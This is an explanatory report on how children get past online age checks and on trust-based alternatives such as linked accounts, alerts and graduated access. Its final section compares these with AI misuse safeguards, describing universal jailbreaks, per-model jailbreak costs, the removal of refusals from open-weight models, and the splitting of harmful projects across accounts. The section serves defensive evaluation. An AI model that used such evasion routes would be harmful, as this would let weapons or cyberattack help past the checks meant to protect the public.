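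### What children say would stop them

BMG Research surveyed British children and asked the 823 who had got past an age check what might make them less likely to do it again. They could choose several answers.

| Possible deterrent | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Checks that are harder to get around or feel more accurate | 44% |
| Worry about a permanent account ban | 40% |
| Telling parents about an attempt | 39% |
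| Better understanding of the risks | 36% |
| Worry about getting into trouble with parents | 36% |
| Clearer punishments for false information | 28% |
| Checks that have to be redone regularly | 28% |
| None of these | 12% |

BMG's summary describes the top three as the choice of "a large majority", but fewer than half of the children chose each one. Harder checks came first, which is plausible because current checks are so easy to bypass. Among the children who had pretended to be older, 71% found it easy, as did 64% of those who had changed their apparent location.

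Answers like these are weak evidence of what children would do. A child loses nothing by ticking a box, and one who would be "less likely" to bypass a check might still do it most weeks. The question also doesn't mention what she would give up by complying. A 14-year-old may sincerely say that a ban would put her off, then take the risk when all her friends are on the app. BMG asked only children who had bypassed a check, so it missed those whom a difficult check or the fear of a ban had already stopped.

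Other answers in the same survey give reasons for doubt. More than a third said that a better understanding of the risks would deter them, but most already recognised some. Nearly half knew they might see upsetting content and 45% that they might end up talking to strangers, while only 6% thought none of the listed risks applied to them. Some may have learned of the risks only after bypassing a check, but awareness is not enough to stop everyone.

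Notifications would also often tell parents something they already knew. When BMG matched children's answers with their parents', it found that 25% of all children had got past a check with a parent's knowledge and 14% without it. A notification would therefore be news to only about a third of the parents concerned. Parents who already knew might still act, since hearing about each attempt is different from having a general idea. A platform could test this by notifying a random half of families and counting later attempts, though it would need to exclude children whom a notification could endanger.

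The threat of a permanent ban is also weaker when a child has less to lose, as with one girl in the Australian focus groups who had a spare account. A child without a spare may come back with a new account and an older false age, which would leave her less protected than she was before the ban.

A ban also discourages young users from correcting a false age. Suppose a 14-year-old who registered as 19 has begun getting messages from adults she doesn't know and now wants the teenage settings. If correcting her age means losing her account, which she values more than the protections, she will leave the false age in place. Fear of losing the account can also stop her from reporting the adults. If the service instead moves her to the teen version, and she values the protections more than the features she loses, she gains by telling the truth.

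A gambling site has no teen version for a teenager who gave a false age, so closing her account is the only sensible response. A social network that accepts 14-year-olds could instead correct her age, let her keep her contacts and reserve bans for people who endanger others.

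## Designs that rely on trust

When a 14-year-old tells her mother about messages from a stranger, her mother learns something that an age check or filter would probably have missed. Trust-based designs try to make this kind of cooperation more likely. They include parental controls that a teenager agrees to, alerts that bring in an adult during a crisis, rules that a family works out together, and access that widens with age.

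### How cooperation protects a young person

Friction makes a bypass harder, while cooperation makes a child less inclined to try one. In the earlier group of children, access was worth anything from 0 to 10 points. If a bypass takes 1 point of effort and the service shuts these children out, 90% will try it. If the service instead offers a teen version with 60% of the value, the bypass gains them at most 4 points, and 75% will try it. If each child would also lose 1 point by letting down a parent who trusts them, the share falls to 50%.

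When children share a bypass with each other, it weakens designs that rely on trust less than designs that rely on friction. In an invented example, if the bypass takes no effort, 75% of the children in the trust-based design use it, compared with all of the children whom the service shut out. The example assumes that children care about letting a parent down.

Even a check that is easy to fool can work on some children, who comply because it tells them they are too young. Internet Matters found that 34% of the British children who had met an age check chose not to complete it. Some couldn't be bothered, and others said the check had made them realise that the content was for older people. One 14-year-old girl said she scrolls past, because "If it's not made for a certain age group, then there's no point".

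When a young person cooperates, she also tells an adult what is going on. A filter on the home network doesn't cover what a friend shows her at school, and a chatbot's classifier can't detect threats in another app. If she got onto a service with a false age, she may be the only person who knows she is there.

Whether a young user asks for help depends partly on what she might lose by asking. A parent who would confiscate her phone and a platform that would close her account give her the same reason to stay silent. Parents can promise in advance that she won't lose the phone for asking, though they may regret the promise if she needs to stop using a service.

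### Where parents' knowledge comes from

For decades, psychologists found that teenagers got into less trouble if their parents knew where they were and who they were with. Many concluded that parents should watch them more closely. In 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, psychologists working in Sweden, pointed out that this research had measured what parents knew but not how they had learned it.

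Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 14-year-olds and their parents. They distinguished what parents learned because the child volunteered it, what they learned by asking, and what they learned through rules that made the child get permission or report plans. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what the child volunteered, which was also the source most closely associated with less delinquency. In 2010, they and a colleague reported on 938 young people they had followed for two years. How much the young people volunteered predicted how much their parents would know later, while parents' questions and rules did not.

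Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006), in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, called it premature to conclude from this that parents have little influence, because the way parents behave may affect how much a child discloses. A father who stays calm about a broken window may hear about something more serious a year later. A survey would count this as the child's disclosure, although the father helped bring it about. Other research has found that teenagers tell their parents more about their friends when they get on well with their mothers and when they think parents have a right to know.

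Delinquency may also reduce disclosure, since a teenager who has started shoplifting has more to hide. Stattin and Kerr's measure of disclosure combined talking freely with not keeping secrets, and a teenager can do the first without the second. She might describe her day over dinner but leave out her second account. The original study was also about where 14-year-olds went and what they did there, before most of them carried a phone. It gives good reason to doubt that watching children more closely is the main way to learn about their lives, but it did not test any online safeguard.

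### Four kinds of parental involvement

Parents can watch what a child does online, link their account to the child's, rely on alerts, or agree on rules with the child. Many families combine these.

| Arrangement | What the parent learns | What it needs from the young person | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Messages, searches or location | Nothing, if the parent does it secretly | The child uses another device or account |
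| Linked accounts | Settings and some warnings | Agreement to link and stay linked | The child ends the link or opens another account |
| Distress alerts | That a conversation suggested serious danger | Willingness to confide in the service | The child says nothing or confides elsewhere |
| Negotiated rules | Whatever the child chooses to tell | A promise the child helped to write | The child breaks the promise secretly |

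Surveillance needs the least cooperation from young people, but it can reduce the goodwill that disclosure depends on. In 2018 Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted of 37 parental-control apps in Google's app store. Of these reviews, 76% gave one star. The reviewers complained that the apps were too restrictive, invaded their privacy and damaged their relationships with their parents.

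App reviews attract angry people, and a 13-year-old may give an app one star because it stopped her from playing games at midnight, as it was meant to. We therefore can't tell from the low ratings how most monitored children feel or whether the apps protected them. The complaints about privacy deserve more weight, because a child who feels spied on has a reason to move her private life to a device her parents don't control.

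Many British children who say online privacy is important may be thinking of strangers and criminals rather than their parents. BMG Research found that 86% thought it important that their online activity was private. But when it asked what online privacy meant to them, children most often mentioned hiding personal information and keeping accounts safe from hackers (40% each). Only 27% mentioned keeping their online activity private.

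Researchers who study parenting and media distinguish rules and technical limits from talking with children about what they do and see. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lin Chen and Jingyuan Shi found that restriction did more to reduce the time children spent on media, while discussion and shared use did more to reduce the risks. Relying too heavily on restrictions can also leave children less able to regulate themselves, according to earlier work summarised in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026).

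Most research of this kind compares families that chose their own approach. As with web filters, restriction can look worse than it is because some parents turn to it after something has gone wrong. Parents who have time for long talks may also have more time to supervise. The findings support adding discussion to limits, but give little reason to remove an 11-year-old's limits.

### What parents want from chatbots

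Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They showed the parents invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot about topics such as getting round a school firewall, faking an age online and climbing on the roof to see the stars. They asked each parent what worried them, how the chatbot should have replied and what they would want to know about the exchange.

Twenty parents wanted an alert when something concerning came up. Thirteen wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries, often in addition to alerts. Only one wanted to sit beside the child during the conversation. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, and parents of older ones tended to prefer alerts. Some parents expected to monitor less over time, so that an older child could ask for help in a sensitive situation without fearing that a parent would read every word.

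The parents also wanted the chatbot to discuss requests with the child. Fourteen said it should explain what was wrong with a request, and fourteen said it should ask what the child meant. Ten wanted it to send the child to a parent or other family member. The parents objected when the chatbot undermined a rule, such as when it suggested that a child blocked by the school firewall wait until they got home.

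These preferences may not last in daily use. The researchers chose exchanges that would worry some parents, and a parent who has just read several of them will probably ask for more oversight than one who gets alerts every week. Each exchange was also a single question and answer, so parents were not reacting to a conversation that had gone on for months.

The study included no children, which matters more for alerts than for most features. Several parents were troubled that a child might ask a chatbot something they would hide from an adult, and one mentioned the expectation that it "will not reveal" the question. But some children may ask only because they expect the chatbot to keep the question private. Driscoll and colleagues propose that children's chats stay private by default and that parents state why they need access and for how long. They also suggest that an alert should lead to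 a short conversation between parent and child, with closer monitoring only if needed and only until the concern passes. They have not tested whether families would use such a system.

### ChatGPT's linked accounts

A parent who links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and change settings for sensitive content and data. Either the parent or the teenager can set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default. OpenAI also notifies linked parents in "limited high-risk situations", and in August 2026 it added notifications related to eating disorders. It limits what these notifications reveal.

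When the company introduced the controls in September 2025, it said that parents would not be able to read their teenager's chats. It also said that a teenager could end the link, but that it would notify the parent if this happened. The notice gives the teenager a reason to stay linked and the parent a chance to ask what happened.

A teenager can avoid triggering the notice by keeping the linked account for homework and having her private conversations in a second account that her parent doesn't know about. Her parent would get no alerts and might take that as a good sign. If she ended the link instead, her parent would at least know that something had changed.

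ChatGPT for Teens does not depend on a parent's involvement, so an unlinked teenager keeps the stricter content rules but loses the alerts and the parent's settings. If the second account has a false adult age that the model doesn't detect, she loses the stricter rules too.

An invented example shows how much alerts depend on teenagers' cooperation. Suppose 100 teenagers in serious distress would confide in ChatGPT, and 40 of them have linked accounts. If 10 of those 40 stop confiding because they know about the alerts, and the system recognises the danger in 80% of the other 30, it alerts the parents of 24 teenagers.

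| Change | Parents alerted |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| The system recognises 90% of cases instead of 80% | 27 |
| The ten who stopped confiding keep talking | 32 |
| Twice as many teenagers link their accounts | 48 |

Better detection helps least here, because most losses occur before the system has anything to detect. The last row assumes that newly linked teenagers react to the alerts as those already linked did, but teenagers who had refused to link may be the most likely to stop confiding in the system.

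False alarms can also wear down trust. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given week, and that the system catches 80 of them but also flags 0.2% of the others. It would send about 280 alerts, about 200 of them mistaken. If a parent reacts angrily to a mistaken alert, perhaps one triggered by a short story or a dark joke, the teenager learns to be more guarded. A trained reviewer could remove many of the mistaken alerts, but a stranger would then be reading the teenager's conversation.

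### Talking to parents and bypassing checks

Internet Matters found that 37% of children who did not discuss their online activities with their parents had bypassed an age check in the previous two months, compared with 26% of those who did discuss them. The organisation suggests that open communication may encourage safer behaviour. The AVP Association goes further and infers that such communication is "itself a protective factor".

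That may be true, but bypassing could also cause the silence. A boy who has used his father's ID has a reason to avoid the subject with his parents. Some children may also be both more secretive and more inclined to break rules, or have parents with little time to talk to or supervise them.

Age explains at most part of the gap. Older children bypass checks more often (35% of those aged 13 or over, compared with 29% of those aged 12 or under) and probably talk to their parents less. But even if every child who kept quiet was 13 or over and every child who talked was 12 or under, the gap would be six points, and it is actually 11.

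The figures also combine secret bypasses with ones parents had agreed to. Parents who talk with their children are probably more likely to know about a bypass and allow it. If so, the two groups differ by more than 11 points in secret bypassing, the kind that openness might prevent. A better test would be to offer a random half of families help starting these conversations, then compare how often children in each half bypassed checks over the following months.

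### What Australian parents stopped noticing

The eSafety Commissioner asked Australian parents whether their child had used social media in the past four weeks and compared their answers with the child's. Among parents whose child had used it, the share who were unaware rose from 23.3% just before the under-16 ban to 33.3% three months into it. The share who were certain fell from 67.6% to 52.2%, and more parents thought their child had used it without being certain.

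The ban may have reduced parents' awareness by leading children to hide their use or parents to assume that the law had stopped it. But the eSafety Commissioner notes that heavy publicity in late 2025 may have made parents unusually attentive just before the ban, in which case their awareness may have been returning to normal. Without a comparison group, the survey cannot separate these explanations.

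Parents' awareness of their children's messaging, online gaming and chatbot use did not change. This suggests a cause specific to social media rather than a general decline in attention to what their children did online. All three explanations fit this pattern.

The share of parents who were unaware rose only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. In the younger group, it went from 35.4% to 49.1%. These parents also reported slightly fewer arguments about social media. Their children may have lost interest in it, or may have stopped asking for permission and kept using it. One parent of an older child described the second pattern, saying the child had deleted the apps and then started using them again "sneakily behind our backs". Another parent complained that the ban had taught their child to be sneaky.

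Researchers could learn more from the survey by asking the children who still use social media whether their parents know and, if not, why not. A child who says "they never asked" and one who says "they would take my phone" need different responses. In both cases, a parent who thinks the child is off the platform is unlikely to ask what happens there, so the child may have to deal with a problem alone, a risk that a count of closed accounts would not show.

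### Parents who help, and homes that are unsafe

A trust-based design often gives a parent the final say, and some parents use it to defeat the safeguard. Among British parents, 26% had allowed a bypass, including 17% who actively helped and 9% who knowingly ignored it. In Internet Matters' focus groups, families said that parents did this when they knew the activity and thought it was safe. A 12-year-old girl said her mother had supplied her own ID so that the girl could livestream on TikTok. The girl explained that her mother trusted her and that she didn't show her face.

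The mother knew what her daughter was doing and had probably thought about the risks, which an age check cannot do. But the mother's ID led TikTok to treat the person streaming as an adult, which may have switched off other protections. A platform could avoid this by letting a parent approve one feature while the account keeps the child's real age.

Parents also pay for tools that can get around age checks. BMG Research found that a parent paid for the VPN of 43% of the children who were using one, while only 4% of all children had learned from a parent how to get past an age check. Most of these paying parents probably want privacy or security, or already had a VPN for the household.

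Parents are less likely to know that their children have bypassed a check as the children get older. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 8% had done so without their parent knowing, compared with 16% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 18% of 16- and 17-year-olds. Older children also bypass checks more often, but even among those who had bypassed one, the share whose parents were unaware rose from about 29% in the youngest group to 42% in the oldest. A design that relies on parents to notice will therefore miss more of the bypassing by older teenagers.

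Some children cannot safely involve a parent. An abusive father could learn from a distress alert that his daughter has been describing what he does, or a family could learn of a boy's sexuality and punish him for it. Young people in such homes have the most reason to keep quiet if they know alerts exist. The Australian regulator already allows for a similar fear by not telling the platform a child's age after a complaint about bullying.

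A service could let a teenager choose another adult in advance, such as an aunt or school counsellor, and could tell her what it will share before it sends anything. Both would probably make it easier for her to confide. But a warning can delay help in an emergency, and a teenager might choose someone unhelpful or dangerous, such as a friend's older brother. A trained reviewer could decide who should receive the alert, but a few messages may not show whether a home is safe. Researchers do not yet know how many young people stop confiding because of alerts, or how many get help in time because of them.

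### Access that grows with age

Graduated access opens a service to young people in stages instead of all at once on a birthday. Several teenagers in the Australian focus groups proposed something like this when Nansen and colleagues asked how they would redesign the rules. Two boys, aged 15 and 16, would have let younger users message friends on Snapchat but restricted features such as Spotlight (its feed of public videos) and the map that shows where friends are. A 13-year-old girl wanted access to depend on school year, so that "everyone kind of gets it at the same time".

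Her idea is to base access on school year instead of birthday. With a minimum age of 16, only about half the class can lawfully have an account midway through the school year in which everyone turns 16. The rest feel left out and have plenty of friends who can pass a face check for them or lend them a login. Using school year would avoid dividing classmates, but schools would have to confirm each pupil's year, and platforms would need another rule for children taught at home.

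Graduated access also offers a compromise between children and parents. When the eSafety Commissioner asked what age was right for having social media accounts, children's answers averaged 13.6 years, and parents' answers about their own child averaged 15.2. A service could offer messaging with known contacts at the lower age and public posting at the higher one. Many British parents already loosen control gradually. BMG Research found that 2% of parents of 11- and 12-year-olds did not try to limit what their child did online, compared with 6% at ages 13 to 15 and 22% at 16 and 17.

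Unlocking features in stages by age reduces what a child gains by lying, since a 14-year-old who already has her group chat would be lying only to get the remaining features. But it also creates more age limits to enforce, and estimating age from a face is too imprecise to reliably tell a 13-year-old from a 14-year-old. A service with several stages would need the child's real age from a document, a school or a parent, and for most families that means trusting the parent.

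Many countries license young drivers in stages. A learner first drives under supervision, then alone with limits, such as no late-night trips and few teenage passengers, and later gets a full licence. Evaluations in North America and New Zealand have found fewer crashes among the youngest drivers after such systems began. This evidence is strong because police and hospitals record serious crashes, and American states adopted the rules at different times, which lets researchers compare them. However, some American research has found more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds, perhaps because some teenagers waited until they could skip the stages and so had less practice.

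That result would matter for social media if young people also learn to handle its risks through practice. A 16-year-old who gets full access at once is plausibly less prepared than one who has spent two years with a limited account, but research on driving cannot establish this. Supervised practice teaches a driver to judge speed and distance, but it is less clear what a limited account teaches a child about a manipulative stranger.

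Limits on young drivers are also easier to enforce than limits on children online. Parents do much of the enforcement because they often own the car and can see when it is gone. Police can stop a car and ask for the licence, and a driver who breaks the rules may have to wait longer for a full one. A child carries her phone with her and can open a second free account in a minute. Most online services also give her little reason to wait, since a child who lied about her age at 12 often has the same account at 16, with more followers, as one who waited.

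A platform could test graduated access among 14-year-olds whose parents agree by opening one feature, such as public posting, to a randomly chosen half of them. It could then compare the two halves on unwanted contact, second accounts and how often they asked an adult for help. The comparison could continue until both halves had full access, to check whether the restrictions had only postponed the harm.

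## What carries over to safeguards against AI misuse

AI companies also try to stop their models from helping people build weapons or attack computer systems. These safeguards combine detection, friction and trust too, but most of the people an attack would hurt are strangers to the attacker. Surveys of children who get past age checks can therefore only suggest what might go wrong. Direct evidence of some of the same weaknesses comes from the companies' own tests and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tries to break the safeguards of leading models.

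### Shared weaknesses

When enough children look for a gap in an age check, one of them usually finds it. AI models have gaps too. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests, so an attacker does not have to find a new one for each question. AISI's testers are experts, so their success does not show that a crowd of amateurs would succeed. But attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

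Once a jailbreak is shared, other people can use it with much less effort. AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. Its expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak. AISI credits the difference to better safeguards, including companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. But only the first person to find the jailbreak has to spend those 7 hours. If that person published it, others might need only minutes to use it, until the company fixed the gap.

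Retries are harder to limit with a chatbot than with a face scan, because rewording a question is a normal way to use a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of a set number of attacks. In a simpler test, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks. At that rate, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time, though the real figure would probably be lower, as with face scans. OpenAI also ran the test without the extra classifiers it uses in the product.

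A user who claims to be a security researcher gives a chatbot no more proof than a 13-year-old who says her question is for school. The claim may matter a great deal, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. The evidence from young people is only an analogy here, because the tests in which testers posed as 13-year-olds did not measure how often false claims about a user's profession work.

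Attackers may also move to a less protected model. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's tools. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

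If all four models were equally useful to an attacker, only the $58 price would matter, and making the two strongest models even harder to break would achieve nothing. FAR.AI expects attackers to try several models, which is plausible, but it tested the models and did not track real attackers.

Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on their own computer. AISI says that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI found this effective for open-weight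 protein models, but further training might undo it.

Displacement works differently here than with pornography, where a rival site offers much the same material. An open-weight model may not be capable enough to help with a serious attack. AISI found that recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been 4 to 7 months earlier. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can therefore give defenders some months to repair software and prepare, a period AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

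### When a few successes are too many

A safeguard for children can fail often and still do a lot of good. If it stops 95% of 10,000 attempts to reach harmful material, it prevents 9,500 exposures, though 500 attempts succeed. For a safeguard against weapons misuse, 500 successes may be far too many, for example if one in 1,000 leads to a catastrophic attack.

| Share of attempts stopped | Attempts that succeed | Chance of at least one attack |
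|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 500 | 39% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1% |

Stopping 95% of attempts helps as much on average against AI misuse as it does with children, since it cuts the expected number of attacks from ten to 0.5. But a single attack could kill thousands of people, so a 39% chance of at least one is still intolerable.

The table also treats all attempts as equally dangerous. Casual users give up first, so the 500 successes would probably come disproportionately from skilled and determined people, and the risk would fall by less than the table suggests.

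On the other hand, one forbidden answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. OpenAI's hypothesis is that an attacker would need tailored help with many steps, so it says it is less worried about a single biological answer getting past one layer of safeguards. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" in its general products.

If OpenAI is right, universal jailbreaks are far more dangerous than single answers obtained by luck. Suppose an attacker needs help with ten steps, and each request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguard. Even with 20 tries at each step, the chance of completing all ten is only about 1%, and the many refusals would give the company many chances to notice the attack. With a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, three tries at each step, or at most 30 requests, would give an 85% chance of completing all ten. The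 real chance could be lower, because the jailbreak might always fail on one crucial step.

People who try to misuse AI also differ from most young people who get past an age check, who are not malicious and whom the check is meant to protect. A company can cut off someone who wants to build a weapon without defeating the safeguard's purpose. But it can't expect that person to cooperate or confide in anyone, so much of what makes trust-based designs useful for teenagers doesn't apply.

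However, many people who try jailbreaks mean no harm. An automated monitor can mistakenly flag a curious 15-year-old who tries one for fun, or a biologist with a legitimate question, as an attacker. Such mistakes therefore mostly affect people who were never a threat.

### How laboratories measure resistance

AISI's main measure of safeguard strength is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. A result in one area is a poor guide to results in others. According to Davies, finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, which is also true of age checks.

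Expert hours also don't measure how much harm would follow. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to connect effort to harm. A developer has experts estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, then uses that estimate to model how many would-be misusers would be deterred. The developer can update the result after release and respond if the risk rises. This resembles the cost model for children who bypass a check, but it is harder to test because researchers can't survey terrorists about what would deter them.

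Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype set of classifiers, which check requests and answers, withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, and a public challenge to break it still produced one universal jailbreak.

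*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the next version, which combines separate classifiers with probes, small classifiers that need little computation. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 5,000 of every ten million requests, compared with 38,000 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. If only ten of the ten million requests were dangerous, at least 4,990 of the 5,000 flags would be mistakes. The system added less than one-fortieth as much computation as a single classifier that checks the whole exchange.

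Human testers attacked this system for more than 1,700 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence against an easy universal jailbreak, but an attack that got such answers to seven of the eight would not have counted as universal. FAR.AI uses a looser definition, counting a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, so results from different laboratories can't be ranked against each other.

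Stronger safeguards often block more legitimate work. SecureBio, an outside tester, gave OpenAI's models a set of biology requests, some of which a model should refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of those, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

A test's result also depends on what the testers can see. Four private firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI, which could also use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks. It says it has since acted on them. One part of its automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip.

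### Bans, patches and bounties

When an account looks risky, OpenAI may watch it more closely, make the model refuse more requests, withdraw advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban the user. A ban doesn't stop other people from using a jailbreak the user relied on, and the user may return under another name, as some Australian children did after losing their social media accounts. OpenAI also warns that people can split a harmful project across several accounts in steps that each look acceptable, so no single account has to look dangerous.

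Bans can also affect people who did nothing wrong. If a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, all of its customers may share one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

Rapid patching tackles sharing more directly, because it can make a jailbreak useless to everyone on the same day. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an around-the-clock response programme. A narrow fix may stop only one wording, as happened with many of the 2023 ChatGPT jailbreaks. OpenAI now also tests systematic variations of old attacks, and none of these variations produced a working exploit on its cyber benchmark. Patching doesn't depend on who the attacker is, so a false identity doesn't weaken it. But the company has to learn about the jailbreak first, and people who want to keep using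 one have a reason to hide it.

Bug bounties pay people who find a weakness to report it privately to the company, which turns some of the many motivated testers into defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI thought new schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic could help in the way that similar schemes help with ordinary software. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence about a safeguard than a claimed one, since the best attackers may not have entered.

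Many AI companies make it hard to report problems. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff look for jailbreaks, so he has an interest in better protection for people who report them. Still, a researcher who fears a ban for testing a model has the same reason not to report a problem as a 14-year-old who fears losing her account.

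### Verified access for professionals

Some people need the help that a safeguard blocks. A security engineer may have to write a small attack program to prove that a flaw is real before a company will fix it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets organisations and individuals apply for a less restricted service. Under the standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing such programs, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders.

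OpenAI runs a separate programme for biology, open only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic and Google also keep their models' strongest cyber capabilities behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

These programmes check what users claim about themselves, as age verification does. They may also reduce circumvention, because a professional with approved access has less reason to look for a jailbreak. This expectation rests on an analogy with teen modes that don't spoil a service for teenagers, and it still needs testing. Verified access does not stop a jailbreak of the standard version from spreading. An approved user can also lend or sell access, though OpenAI would know whose account it was.

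Verification disadvantages people who cannot easily get it. A student or an independent researcher may have a good reason for a request but no institution to vouch for them, much as a young adult without ID can lose access when a face scan gets their age wrong. They have to accept more refusals or use a model with weaker safeguards.

### When layers multiply protection

Suppose an attack has to get past the model's own refusals, a classifier and an account review, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness all three share, about 5% get through, which is 50 times as many, even though each layer can still miss just 10% when tested alone.

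OpenAI tries to avoid shared weaknesses by training the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers and its later checks on accounts. Separate training helps only if the layers fail on different attacks. A company can check this by having testers attack the complete system. If it measures each layer's failure rate alone and multiplies the rates, it may greatly overestimate its protection.

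A borrowed identity can weaken several layers of safeguards at once, even if they share no technical flaw. If an attacker takes over an approved security researcher's account, the model will help with more requests, the classifier will allow more of them, and a reviewer will expect to see work on software flaws. Suppose each of these three layers normally misses 10% of the attacker's requests, so that 0.1% get past all three. If each layer misses 60% instead, about 22% get through. A false age can similarly weaken several protections on a social network if they all depend on the user's age.

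OpenAI plans for the theft of trusted accounts, and individual members of the cyber programme must turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Approved users are still monitored and still can't get the most dangerous kinds of help. In one test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue. Limits that apply regardless of who the user is still give some protection after an account is stolen. In the example, if one of the three layers still missed only 10% of requests, 3.6% would get through instead of 22%.
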